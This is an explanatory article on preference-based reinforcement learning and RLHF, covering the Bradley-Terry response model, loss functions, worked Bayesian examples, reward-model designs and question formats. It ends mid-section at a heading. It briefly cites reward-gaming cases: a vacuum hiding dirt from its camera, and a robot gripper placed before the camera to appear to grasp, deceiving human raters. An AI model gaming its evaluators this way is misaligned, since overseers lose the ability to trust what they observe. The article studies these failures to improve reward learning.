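# Learning a reward model by asking people about an agent's behaviour

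## What the method does and what it takes for granted

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. Each step it takes receives a score, and training changes the agent to increase its total score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the scoring rule. Researchers can instead learn the rule from people by showing them recordings of the agent's behaviour, asking which they prefer, and fitting a rule to their answers. The fitted rule is called a reward model, and work on it goes by two overlapping names, preference-based reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

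The standard example is a backflip, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers trained Hopper, a simulated robot consisting of a single jointed leg, without programming in a definition of a backflip. They watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and marked the clip in each pair that came closer to a flip. After 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour, Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and do it again. Hopper's training was much longer, at about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

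Every part of that story has a name. Hopper's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it observes. One full run leaves a *trajectory*, the record of all the states (or observations) and actions in it. A clip shows a *segment*, a short stretch cut from a trajectory; for the simulated robots a segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or between 15 and 60 steps depending on the task. Each question about a pair of clips is a *query*. A *reward function* r gives a number r(s, a) to each step, where s is the state and a the action, and the sum of these numbers over a whole trajectory is the *return*:

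r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …

The *partial return* is the same sum over one segment. Training aims for a high return, but a policy's return also depends on the *dynamics*, the rule for how the environment moves from one state to the next after an action. In Hopper, the simulator supplies the dynamics.

The method also assumes that the person's answers reflect an existing reward function, the *true reward*. Nobody can write that function down for the backflip, so nobody can check the learned reward against it. Standard benchmark tasks do come with a formula for the true reward. Experimenters can hide this formula from the agent and use it afterwards to evaluate the results. They can also replace the person with a program, called a *synthetic teacher*, that uses the formula to answer the queries.

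### Easy to recognise, hard to specify

The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by one plus three small bonuses, for height (with a weight of 0.3), for effort by the joints in the direction they are already turning (0.1) and for sliding backwards (0.05). It works, but OpenAI judged the resulting flip much less elegant than the one trained from an hour of human feedback. This is a single anecdote from the people who built the method, on a task that suits it well. Still, it illustrates why formulas are awkward to write, since nobody could work out from the idea of a backflip that height should have a weight of 0.3.

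*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) traces the difficulty of writing a reward by hand to four problems. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the job, as a robot vacuum cleaner might by covering up dirt so that its camera no longer detects any. Second, the reward has to both define the goal and guide the learner, and it is hard to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer treatment problem, call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, when a task has several aims, the designer may not know how much weight to give each. Asking people to pick the better of two clips helps with such trade-offs, because they can settle them without naming a number. It may not solve the first problem, since the vacuum cleaner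 could also hide dirt from a person watching a video.

The older alternative to a formula is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes recorded demonstrations by an expert and infers a reward function that would explain them. This requires an expert who can do the task, and a person has no natural way to steer a one-legged robot through a flip. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives aggressive driving and the motion of a many-jointed robot arm as examples that are also hard to demonstrate. Even with a good demonstrator, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that demonstrations generally leave the reward function underdetermined, that the agent struggles to outdo its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

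Choosing between two clips takes less expertise than demonstrating a task. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) orders four kinds of input by the expertise they require. Attaching a reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts. But a choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration contains a decision at every step. The method therefore needs many answers, and much of the research on it is about getting more information from each one.

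### The loop

A person could in principle grade the agent directly, step by step. But modern agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody will watch that much. The reward model fills in for the person between answers. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the backflip project, estimate that a person has to review only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. The procedure runs like this:

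1. The agent acts. Its first policy is random, so the first trajectories show flailing.
2. Software cuts segments from the trajectories and picks a pair to show. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models on resampled data, an *ensemble*, and picked the pairs on which its members disagreed most.
3. A person watches both clips and clicks one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards every "can't tell".
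4. A learning algorithm fits the reward model to the answers. For this it needs a *response model*, an assumption about how probable each answer is, given a reward function. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a clip's chance of winning rises with its lead in partial return.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent, using the reward model's numbers where it would otherwise use a reward from the environment.
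6. The improved agent produces new trajectories, and the process returns to step 1.

In the 2017 experiments these steps ran in parallel. Contractors answered most of the queries on the benchmark tasks, taking three to five seconds each on average. Repeating the steps matters because a reward model trained only on flailing has no basis for judging a near-flip. When the answers stopped too early in the video game Pong, Leike and colleagues saw the agent hit the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point.

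Keeping the reward model separate from the policy has practical advantages. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own, and that the agent can practise on runs nobody has judged. Wirth and colleagues describe two other kinds of method: those that adjust the policy directly from people's answers, without a reward function, and those that learn only to predict which of two trajectories a person would prefer.

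### From robot swarms to language models

The loop predates its use with large neural networks. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had swarms of small robots in mind. An engineer can hardly demonstrate what one robot in a swarm should do, and usually knows only what the swarm should achieve together, so can't specify a reward for each robot either. Instead, the robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, an algorithm fitted an estimate of return to the rankings, and the robot used that estimate to find the next policy to demonstrate. Akrour and colleagues expected an expert to supply a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings, so they kept the estimate simple. Software grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each run by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster, and learned one weight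 per cluster. Cheng and colleagues independently introduced learning from preferences in the same year.

A year later Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, began choosing each demonstration by how much the expert's judgement of it would help. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, but the expert still had to watch whole trajectories. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced these with short clips, most of them 10 steps long. Both clips in a pair started from the same state, which requires a simulator that can be set to any state. Their expert was a program that compared clips with a target policy, so the experiments could not show how well people would do. In 2014 Akrour and colleagues argued that long demonstrations invite ranking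 errors, and that short ones require knowing in advance which starting states are worth examining. They also introduced an explicit model of the user's mistakes that year.

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues applied the idea to driving. Their system generated pairs of trajectories designed so that each answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, and they tested it with real people. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the approach up. Earlier methods mostly described behaviour with a modest set of features and gave each a weight. Christiano's team used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, let clips begin at any point in a trajectory, and applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, with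 less than ten times the human effort, because a short clip takes seconds to judge.

The method then spread to language models, where it became known as RLHF. In the setup described in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an annotator sees a prompt and two answers from the model, and chooses one. The "clip" is usually a single reply, and both replies follow the same prompt, so the problem of unequal starting points disappears. Research on robots and games has stayed close to the 2017 recipe. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most methods there add only ways to need fewer human answers or to train the policy better. *PrefO2O* (October 2026) still used pairs of segments, a reward summed over each, and the Bradley-Terry model.

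### The assumptions

Wirth and colleagues complained in 2017 that most papers in the field don't state their assumptions. Christiano and colleagues state many of theirs, some in footnotes and an appendix. The adjustments they had to make help show where the method is fragile.

The method assumes that a person's answers reflect one unchanging reward function, apart from random errors. But Akrour and colleagues pointed out that a user can change her mind and that several users may share the answering. Christiano's team assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random, because people keep making some errors even when one clip is far better. Errors are a bigger problem when the clips are similar. In *PB²* (2025), Driss, Davey and Akrour found that existing methods perform substantially worse when evaluators err on similar trajectories. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that, among 50 evaluators,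 near-identical behaviour within a single run drew very different feedback. Those evaluators gave feedback in real time instead of comparing clips, so the finding is only indirect evidence about comparisons.

Collecting more answers tends to average out random slips, but not a mistake that every viewer makes in the same way. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. More answers from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick lines into the scene to help people judge depth. The standard robot tasks also penalise large motor torques, but Christiano's team removed that penalty because viewers cannot see torque from any camera angle.

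Other assumptions concern the environment. Wilson and colleagues could start both clips from the same state. If the starting states differ, one clip may show a robot recovering from a stumble while the other shows a robot in full stride, and the viewer has to separate good behaviour from a good starting position. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and to judge only what happens in the clip.

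Adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises the total of any k-step segment by kc, so people's comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine c. This is harmless when all episodes last equally long. But if an episode can end early, whether a longer or shorter episode earns more depends on c. Christiano's team made all episodes the same length, though for a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls over would reveal that falling is bad, and they wanted the agent to learn this from people alone.

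The reward model's input must also include whatever the person's judgement depends on. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) warn in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that hand-coded features may leave it out. In a driving task, they predicted preferences better after learning an additional feature from the comparisons. Raw observations can also omit necessary information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers environments in which different underlying situations produce the same observation. A reward model that receives only the current observation must assign these situations the same reward, however many answers people give.

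| Concerns | Assumption | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The person | All answers follow one fixed reward function | Standards that rise as the agent improves |
| The person | Errors are random | A viewer who always favours the faster clip, whatever the task |
| The person | The clip shows everything relevant | Wear on the robot's motors |
| The environment | Segments allow a fair comparison | One clip opens with the robot upright, the other in mid-fall |
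| The environment | Episodes have equal length | A game that ends at the first mistake |
| The environment | The features or observations suffice | A passenger who cares about the gap to the car behind, which no feature records |

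## Turning answers into a reward function

To fit a reward model, researchers choose a response model and then search for the rewards that best explain people's answers. Almost everyone uses the response model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Take any candidate reward function and add up its rewards over each clip. This gives two partial returns, R₁ and R₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the person prefers segment 1 is

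P(1 beats 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, applied to segment 1's lead in partial return. With no lead, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 5 gives more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

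The formula makes some strong assumptions about people. It weights every step equally, so a very good step can cancel out a very bad one, and a mistake counts the same at the start of the clip as at the end. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead uses a discounted sum, which gives later steps less weight. The formula also requires the probabilities to be consistent across pairs, because the odds multiply. If someone prefers A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, the model puts the chance of preferring A to C at nine in ten.

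*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) replaces the single score assumed to lie behind people's choices with a function that gives the margin by which each option beats each other option, and notes that this can change which policy is best. Suppose policy A always earns 10, while policy B earns 100 in four runs out of ten and nothing in the rest. B has the higher average, 40 against 10, so an agent that maximises average reward should choose B. But A wins six comparisons in ten, so an agent that maximises its chance of winning a comparison should choose A. A smaller change is to keep the logistic curve but replace the partial return with regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes partial return and regret as the two mainstream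 choices.

Many versions of the formula also include a *rationality coefficient* β, which multiplies the lead:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

At β = 0, the person picks either clip with equal probability. As β grows, the person more reliably picks the clip with the higher partial return. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses β to describe how noisy a person's demonstrations are, and β has the same role for comparisons. Some papers, such as *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), use a temperature parameter in this role.

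Comparisons alone can't determine both β and the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix one of them. Bıyık and colleagues limit the size of the reward weights. Christiano and colleagues left β out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so when an annotator is unreliable, the learned rewards differ only slightly between clips.

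### From answers to a loss

Now suppose people have answered a few hundred queries. A candidate reward function gives each answer a probability, and if people answer each query independently, the probability of the whole set is the product of these. The best-fitting reward function is the one that makes the product largest. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to compute, so the software takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flips the sign so that smaller is better:

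loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 beats 2) + μ₂ log P(2 beats 1)]

The sum runs over all the queries. If the person picked segment 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they picked segment 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are ½. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a classifier.

When a person prefers one segment, the loss from that answer is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the chosen segment's partial return minus the other's. The loss is 0.007 when d is 5, 0.69 when d is 0, and 5.007 when d is −5. The steepness of this curve equals the probability the model gave to the other answer, so an answer the model confidently predicted hardly changes the fit, while a surprising one changes it a lot. A tie adds the least loss when the two partial returns are equal.

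*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The open-source library imitation works the same way. According to its *Preference Comparisons* documentation, it treats the difference in return as the input to a binary classifier and trains the reward function with cross-entropy.

Nobody labels individual steps. If people keep preferring clips in which the robot leans forward, steps with a forward lean end up with higher rewards, because that lowers the loss across many clips. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other ways of dividing a clip's total reward among its steps may fit people's answers equally well.

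People can't supply a segment's true total reward, so Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic teacher to try training on totals instead of comparisons. They fitted the reward model to the totals by least squares. On the simulated robots, this worked much worse than fitting comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither approach was consistently better.

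### One answer, worked through

Suppose a wheeled robot is learning to cross a cluttered room, and the reward for a clip is

w₁ × progress + w₂ × bumps

There are three candidate pairs of weights (w₁, w₂). Under (1, −1) a bump cancels one unit of progress, under (1, −3) it cancels three, and under (1, 0) bumps don't matter. Before the person answers, each candidate has a probability of one third. The person then compares segment 1, which shows progress of 4 and one bump, with segment 2, which shows progress of 2 and no bumps, and picks segment 2.

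Under (1, −1), segment 1 has a partial return of 4 − 1 = 3 and segment 2 has 2. Segment 2's return is lower by 1, so its probability of being preferred is 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.269. Under (1, −3), segment 1's return is 4 − 3 = 1, so segment 2's is higher by 1 and its probability of being preferred is 0.731. Under (1, 0), segment 2's return is lower by 2 and the probability is 0.119.

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the probability of the actual answer under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one. The starting probabilities are equal here, so we can divide each candidate's probability for the answer by the sum of those probabilities, 0.269 + 0.731 + 0.119 = 1.119.

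| Weights (w₁, w₂) | R₁ | R₂ | Chance of picking segment 2 | Belief after the answer | Belief with a 10% chance of a random answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 3 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| (1, −3) | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The person gave up two units of progress to avoid one bump, which suggests that a bump is worse than losing two units of progress. Only (1, −3) agrees with that, but the other candidates keep some probability because the model allows for mistakes. How much they keep depends on β. With β = 3, meaning a very reliable person, the same answer would give probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.002. With β = 0.5, it would give 0.30, 0.49 and 0.21.

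The last column adds Christiano and colleagues' guard, a 10% chance of a random answer. A random answer is equally likely to be either segment, so the chance of picking segment 2 becomes 0.9 times the old value plus 0.05. The three chances are then 0.292, 0.708 and 0.157. Dividing them by their sum, 1.157, gives 0.25, 0.61 and 0.14.

That is a small change, because none of the candidates made this answer very unlikely. The guard matters more when somebody clicks the wrong button on an easy question. Suppose the correct weights are (1, −3), and the next query compares a clip of a robot that makes progress of 10 with five bumps to a clip of a robot that stands still. The first clip has a partial return of −5 and the second has 0, so the person should pick the second, but they click the first by mistake. Without the guard, the probability of the correct weights falls from 0.65 to about 0.01.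 With it, the probability falls from 0.61 to about 0.09, which is much easier to recover from.

The guard keeps the probability of every answer between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single answer can shift the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most 19 and add no more than about 3 to the loss. Changing β would not have the same effect. A lower β makes the person less reliable mainly on close calls, and for any fixed β the modelled error rate still shrinks towards zero as the lead grows, whereas real people make some mistakes even when the lead is large. The guard also makes correct answers count for a little less, and the 10% is assumed rather than measured.

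A 10% chance of a random answer is the same as a 5% chance of a flipped one, because half of the random answers are right. Synthetic teachers often make mistakes by flipping answers. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark teacher that has a rationality coefficient and also flips some answers at random.

### Weights on hand-chosen features

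The robot example is a miniature version of one of the two main ways to fit a reward. A designer chooses a list of features φ, such as speed or distance to the nearest obstacle, and assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = w · φ(s)

The software keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer by Bayes' rule, as in the table. In practice, the weights can take any value, so the software can't list every candidate. Katz and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that produces a large collection of weight vectors in which more probable vectors appear more often. The software can predict an answer by averaging over the collection. The spread of the collection shows how uncertain the weights still are.

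Their driving task had four hand-coded features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Because there are only four weights to learn, each answer removes a large share of the possibilities, so the approach suits physical robots and busy people. A designer can also build in prior knowledge. For example, Katz's team defined each feature so that more was better, then ruled out negative weights.

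The result depends on the features. A weighted sum can represent many reward functions, because a feature can be any function of the state. The speed feature, for instance, is the negative squared distance from a target speed. But the designer has to choose the right functions in advance. If the person watching the wheeled robot chose segment 2 because it moved more smoothly, the software would still attribute the choice to bumps, and more answers of the same kind would increase its confidence in the wrong explanation.

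### A neural network

In the other main approach, a neural network learns which features matter. It takes in a state (or observation) and an action and outputs a reward. The software adds up these rewards over each clip and adjusts the network's parameters by gradient descent, repeatedly nudging them to lower the cross-entropy loss. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a network with two layers of 64 units. For Atari games they used a larger one that takes in the last four screen images, so nobody had to define what a ball or an enemy ship is.

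This freedom requires more answers. With 700 of them, Christiano's team nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. For Atari, they collected 5,500 per game and still fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning on several games. The mini-golf study described below used 15 queries per person for each method, but its task was far simpler.

A flexible network can also fit the answers too closely. In the worked example, segment 1's lead is 2w₁ + w₂, and the person picked segment 2. The loss therefore keeps falling as w₂ becomes more negative, so gradient descent would increase the penalty for a bump without limit because of one answer. A network with thousands of parameters can similarly overfit every answer in a small data set, including the mistakes. Most of the practical details in these systems are meant to prevent this.

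*Held-out data.* Researchers set some answers aside and check how well the model predicts them. If the loss on these answers is much higher than the loss on the training answers, the model has memorised its data. Christiano's team set aside 1/e of the answers, about 37%. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds out 10% and keeps the version of the network with the lowest loss on them.

*Regularisation.* A penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters discourages extreme fits. Christiano's team adjusted this penalty during training to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. On some tasks, including all the Atari games, they added dropout, which switches off random units during training so the network can't rely too heavily on any one. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) penalises the squared reward itself, which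 directly limits the runaway weight in the example above.

*Ensembles.* Christiano's team used an ensemble of three networks. They trained each network on a sample of the answers drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. The agent's reward was the average of the three outputs, which evens out errors that only one network makes. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training, and it is optional for anyone reproducing the method.

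*Normalising the output.* Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the zero point of the rewards or separate their scale from β. A reinforcement learning algorithm can be sensitive to both the zero point and the scale, so Christiano's team shifted the rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. An ensemble in the *PrefMoE* experiments instead passes each output through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1.

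The data also change as the agent improves. For Atari, Christiano's team trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips of the agent playing badly would not outweigh the new ones.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a finished reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration (whether answers it gives a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time) and the behaviour it produces. The model's raw scores are not useful for this because their zero point and scale are arbitrary. An experiment with readable reward models showed that good accuracy alone is not enough.

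### Between four weights and a black box

Several designs are meant to be more flexible than a weighted sum, while needing fewer answers than a neural network or being easier to interpret.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) keeps the hand-chosen features but replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. The method assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, so each answer raises or lowers the estimated reward of the trajectories in the query and of others like them. The response model is the probit, which replaces the logistic curve with a very similar one based on the normal distribution.

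In a test of the Gaussian process, a robot arm played mini-golf. Ten people each assigned scores to eight targets, and the robot had to learn from comparisons which shots each person liked. It could vary only the speed and angle of the shot, which were also the features used to predict the reward. After 15 queries, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of a person's answers to new queries, against 62% for a weighted sum of the features. People rated the Gaussian process's best shot 6.9 out of 9, against 3.4 for the weighted sum's.

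The task was hard for the weighted sum, which can favour hitting harder or further left but can never rate a target in the middle highest. The accuracy figures also rest on only five test queries per person. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the Gaussian process did about as well as the linear model, so its extra flexibility did little harm. The Gaussian process's main drawback is that it needs heavy computation when there are many features, and someone still has to choose the features.

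Katz and colleagues addressed the choice of features by adding a fifth to their four driving features. A small neural network learned the fifth from the same comparisons. Fifteen licensed drivers answered 100 queries each, plus 75 more as a test. The fifth feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the original features already predicted best. Adding more learned features brought no significant improvement. The method suits a designer who has most of the right features but suspects that something is missing, because it needs no extra comparisons and keeps the four original weights readable.

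#### Rewards that a person can read

A reward tree is readable from top to bottom. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a step, such as whether the aircraft is below a certain altitude, and ends in a leaf that holds one number, the reward for every step that lands there. Gradient descent doesn't work on yes-or-no rules, so Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, fit the tree in stages:

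1. Use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a return for each whole trajectory.
2. Give each leaf the average of these estimates, weighted by how much time each trajectory spends in the leaf.
3. Add the rule that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted answers, and repeat.
4. Remove rules that contribute too little.

The resulting trees had about 20 leaves. On three simulated flying tasks, with 1,000 answers from a synthetic teacher, agents trained with the trees came fairly close to agents trained with neural networks. Each agent's shortfall was measured against an agent trained on the true reward, as a percentage of a random policy's shortfall. The typical shortfall on a formation-flying task was 12% with a tree and zero with a network, and on a landing task it was 5% with a tree and about 1% with a network. On both tasks the trees better predicted which trajectory the teacher preferred,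 yet the agents trained with them flew worse, so held-out accuracy can't be the only check on a reward model.

The best argument for trees is that people can read them to see what they have learned. Bewley and colleagues read a 17-leaf tree from a task about chasing another aircraft and found that it had learned the true reward's rule against flying below an altitude of 50. It had not learned the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, as none of its rules used a distance below 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward for being far away, which the researchers traced to a single moment in one otherwise good trajectory. Finding such an error in a neural network would be much harder. However, these experiments used no human answers, and the designer still chose the features.

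### When some moments count more than others

Every design so far assumes that a person judges a clip by adding up its steps with equal weight, or by summary features of the whole trajectory. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, doubt this for two reasons. People pay special attention to striking moments, such as a fall. Whether a step is good can also depend on what came before it. For example, a rotation completes a double backflip only if the agent has already done the first one.

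Their model gives a segment the score

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

where H is the number of steps. The reward r_t depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole clip, including what happens later. The weights sum to one. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, computes both, and the score then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the partial return. If every weight is equal and each reward depends only on the current step, this becomes the standard model again, up to scale.

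The team themselves labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per task, fitted several reward models to the same answers, and trained agents with each reward model. The table gives average scores. A score of 100 is expert level for the mazes and walking robots, and the robot arm's score is its success rate in percent. An LSTM is an older type of network that also retains information from earlier steps.

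| Tasks | Per-step network | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping robots | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The advantage is largest in the mazes, where whether a step is good depends on where the robot is heading. On the walking and hopping tasks, most of the gap to the per-step network comes from one Hopper data set, where that network averaged 12 and varied greatly between runs. On the robot arm the difference is small. Kim and colleagues also used 300 queries to teach Hopper a double backflip, which an agent with a per-step reward failed to learn.

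The agent receives r_t at each step without the weight w_t, so it maximises a different sum from the one the model fitted to people's choices. In the benchmark experiments, the agent also chose its actions from the current state alone, even though its reward depended on the past. The method still works well, but it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the unequal weights and how much from the memory of earlier steps. The LSTM, which had memory but no weights, did only slightly better than the per-step network in the mazes, but it is also a different kind of network.

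Models that look at whole sequences have also done better with other annotators. Yuan and colleagues used crowdsourced answers from 100 people to compare a per-step network with PrefMMT, a 2025 transformer that processes states and actions separately before combining them. PrefMMT averaged 77 against 61 on walking and hopping, and 49 against 26 in the mazes. Their own model combines four such scorers, on the theory that different annotators apply different standards, and it averaged 84 on walking and hopping and 55 in the mazes. But the per-step network did as well as either transformer at closing a window with a robot arm, where the motion is always much the same. A per-step network therefore seems a reasonable first choice for short, uniform movements, and a sequence model is worth its extra complexity when the value of a step depends on the steps before it.

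Yuan and colleagues still describe the per-step network as the most common approach. It is the starting point in *UBP2* (2026) and even in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies errors that depend on what the clips show. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), where the judgements come from a vision-language model, uses Bradley-Terry for pairs and its extension, the Plackett-Luce model, for ranked lists. The transformer methods compute a segment's score differently, but they also feed it into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimise the cross-entropy loss.

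## Choosing the form of the question

Picking the better of two clips is easy, but each choice gives the reward model little information. Researchers have therefore tried letting people say more, through a tie button, a ranking, a slider, a score, a sentence or a list of reasons, each of which needs its own response model.

An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is enough to halve the remaining possibilities. It carries that much only if all the values were equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes. The table gives this maximum for several forms of question, and the number of clips a person has to watch for each.

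| Form | Clips watched | Most bits per answer | Bits per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pick one of two, or "about equal" | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rank four | 4 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Slider with 21 positions | 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Pick one of two groups of two | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pick one of two and tick any of five reasons | 2 | 6 | 3 |

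People make mistakes, which reduce the information in some forms of answer more than others, so the last column alone is not a reason to avoid plain comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' guard against random answers in effect assumes that people flip 5% of their answers. At that rate, a comparison carries at most 0.71 bits instead of 1. A score can lose much more, because a viewer who can only tell good clips from bad ones supplies one bit, however many numbers are on the scale.

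### Pairs and ties

Response times for the basic question vary widely. People in a user study for *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) averaged 2.8 seconds per pairwise choice, slightly less than Christiano's contractors. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with partial or complete paralysis compared videos of a kitchen robot. They got through about 41 pairs in half an hour, or one every 44 seconds.

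The length of the clips matters too. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people took a while to work out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, so the team used the shortest clips for which this was true. Single frames worked badly on the robot tasks, where matching the results from clips would have taken far more comparisons. In Atari games, longer clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context. The team suspected that short clips confused people in the game Qbert, where the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level.

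A tie button gives people a way out when two clips are equally good. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a number δ, the smallest difference in return that the person can perceive:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R₁ − R₂)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(1 beats 2) × P(2 beats 1)

With δ = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. With δ = 1, the value the paper uses, two clips with the same return produce a tie 46% of the time. If one clip has a return higher by 3, ties fall to 10% and the person picks the better clip 88% of the time. In the paper's simulations, the tie button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The human participants had to choose one of the clips, so the benefit for real people is less certain.

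"Can't tell" and "tie" should be separate buttons, because a tie is evidence that the two returns are close, whereas "can't tell" may only mean that the camera missed something.

### Picking from several clips, and ranking them

Bradley-Terry extends easily to a choice among K clips:

P(pick clip k) = exp(R_k) / (exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_K))

Asking a person to pick the best of K clips gives at most log₂ K bits of information, and the person has to watch and remember all K clips. This takes fewer clicks than comparing the clips in separate pairs, but per clip watched, the best of four is no more informative than two pairs, and the best of eight is less informative.

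A ranking provides more information from the same viewing. Its usual response model, Plackett-Luce, treats the person as picking the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on, and multiplies the probabilities of these choices. But sorting takes effort. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* counts a ranking of k items as k units of effort and a pair as one, and says that k log k would also be reasonable for a ranking. Ranking four clips then yields at most 1.1 bits per unit by the first count and 0.6 by the second (with logarithms to base 2), which makes it barely better than a pair by the first and clearly worse by the second.

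Researchers can also use rankings to learn several reward functions at once when the answers come from people who want different things, as Bıyık (2022) does in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*.

### How much better, and how good

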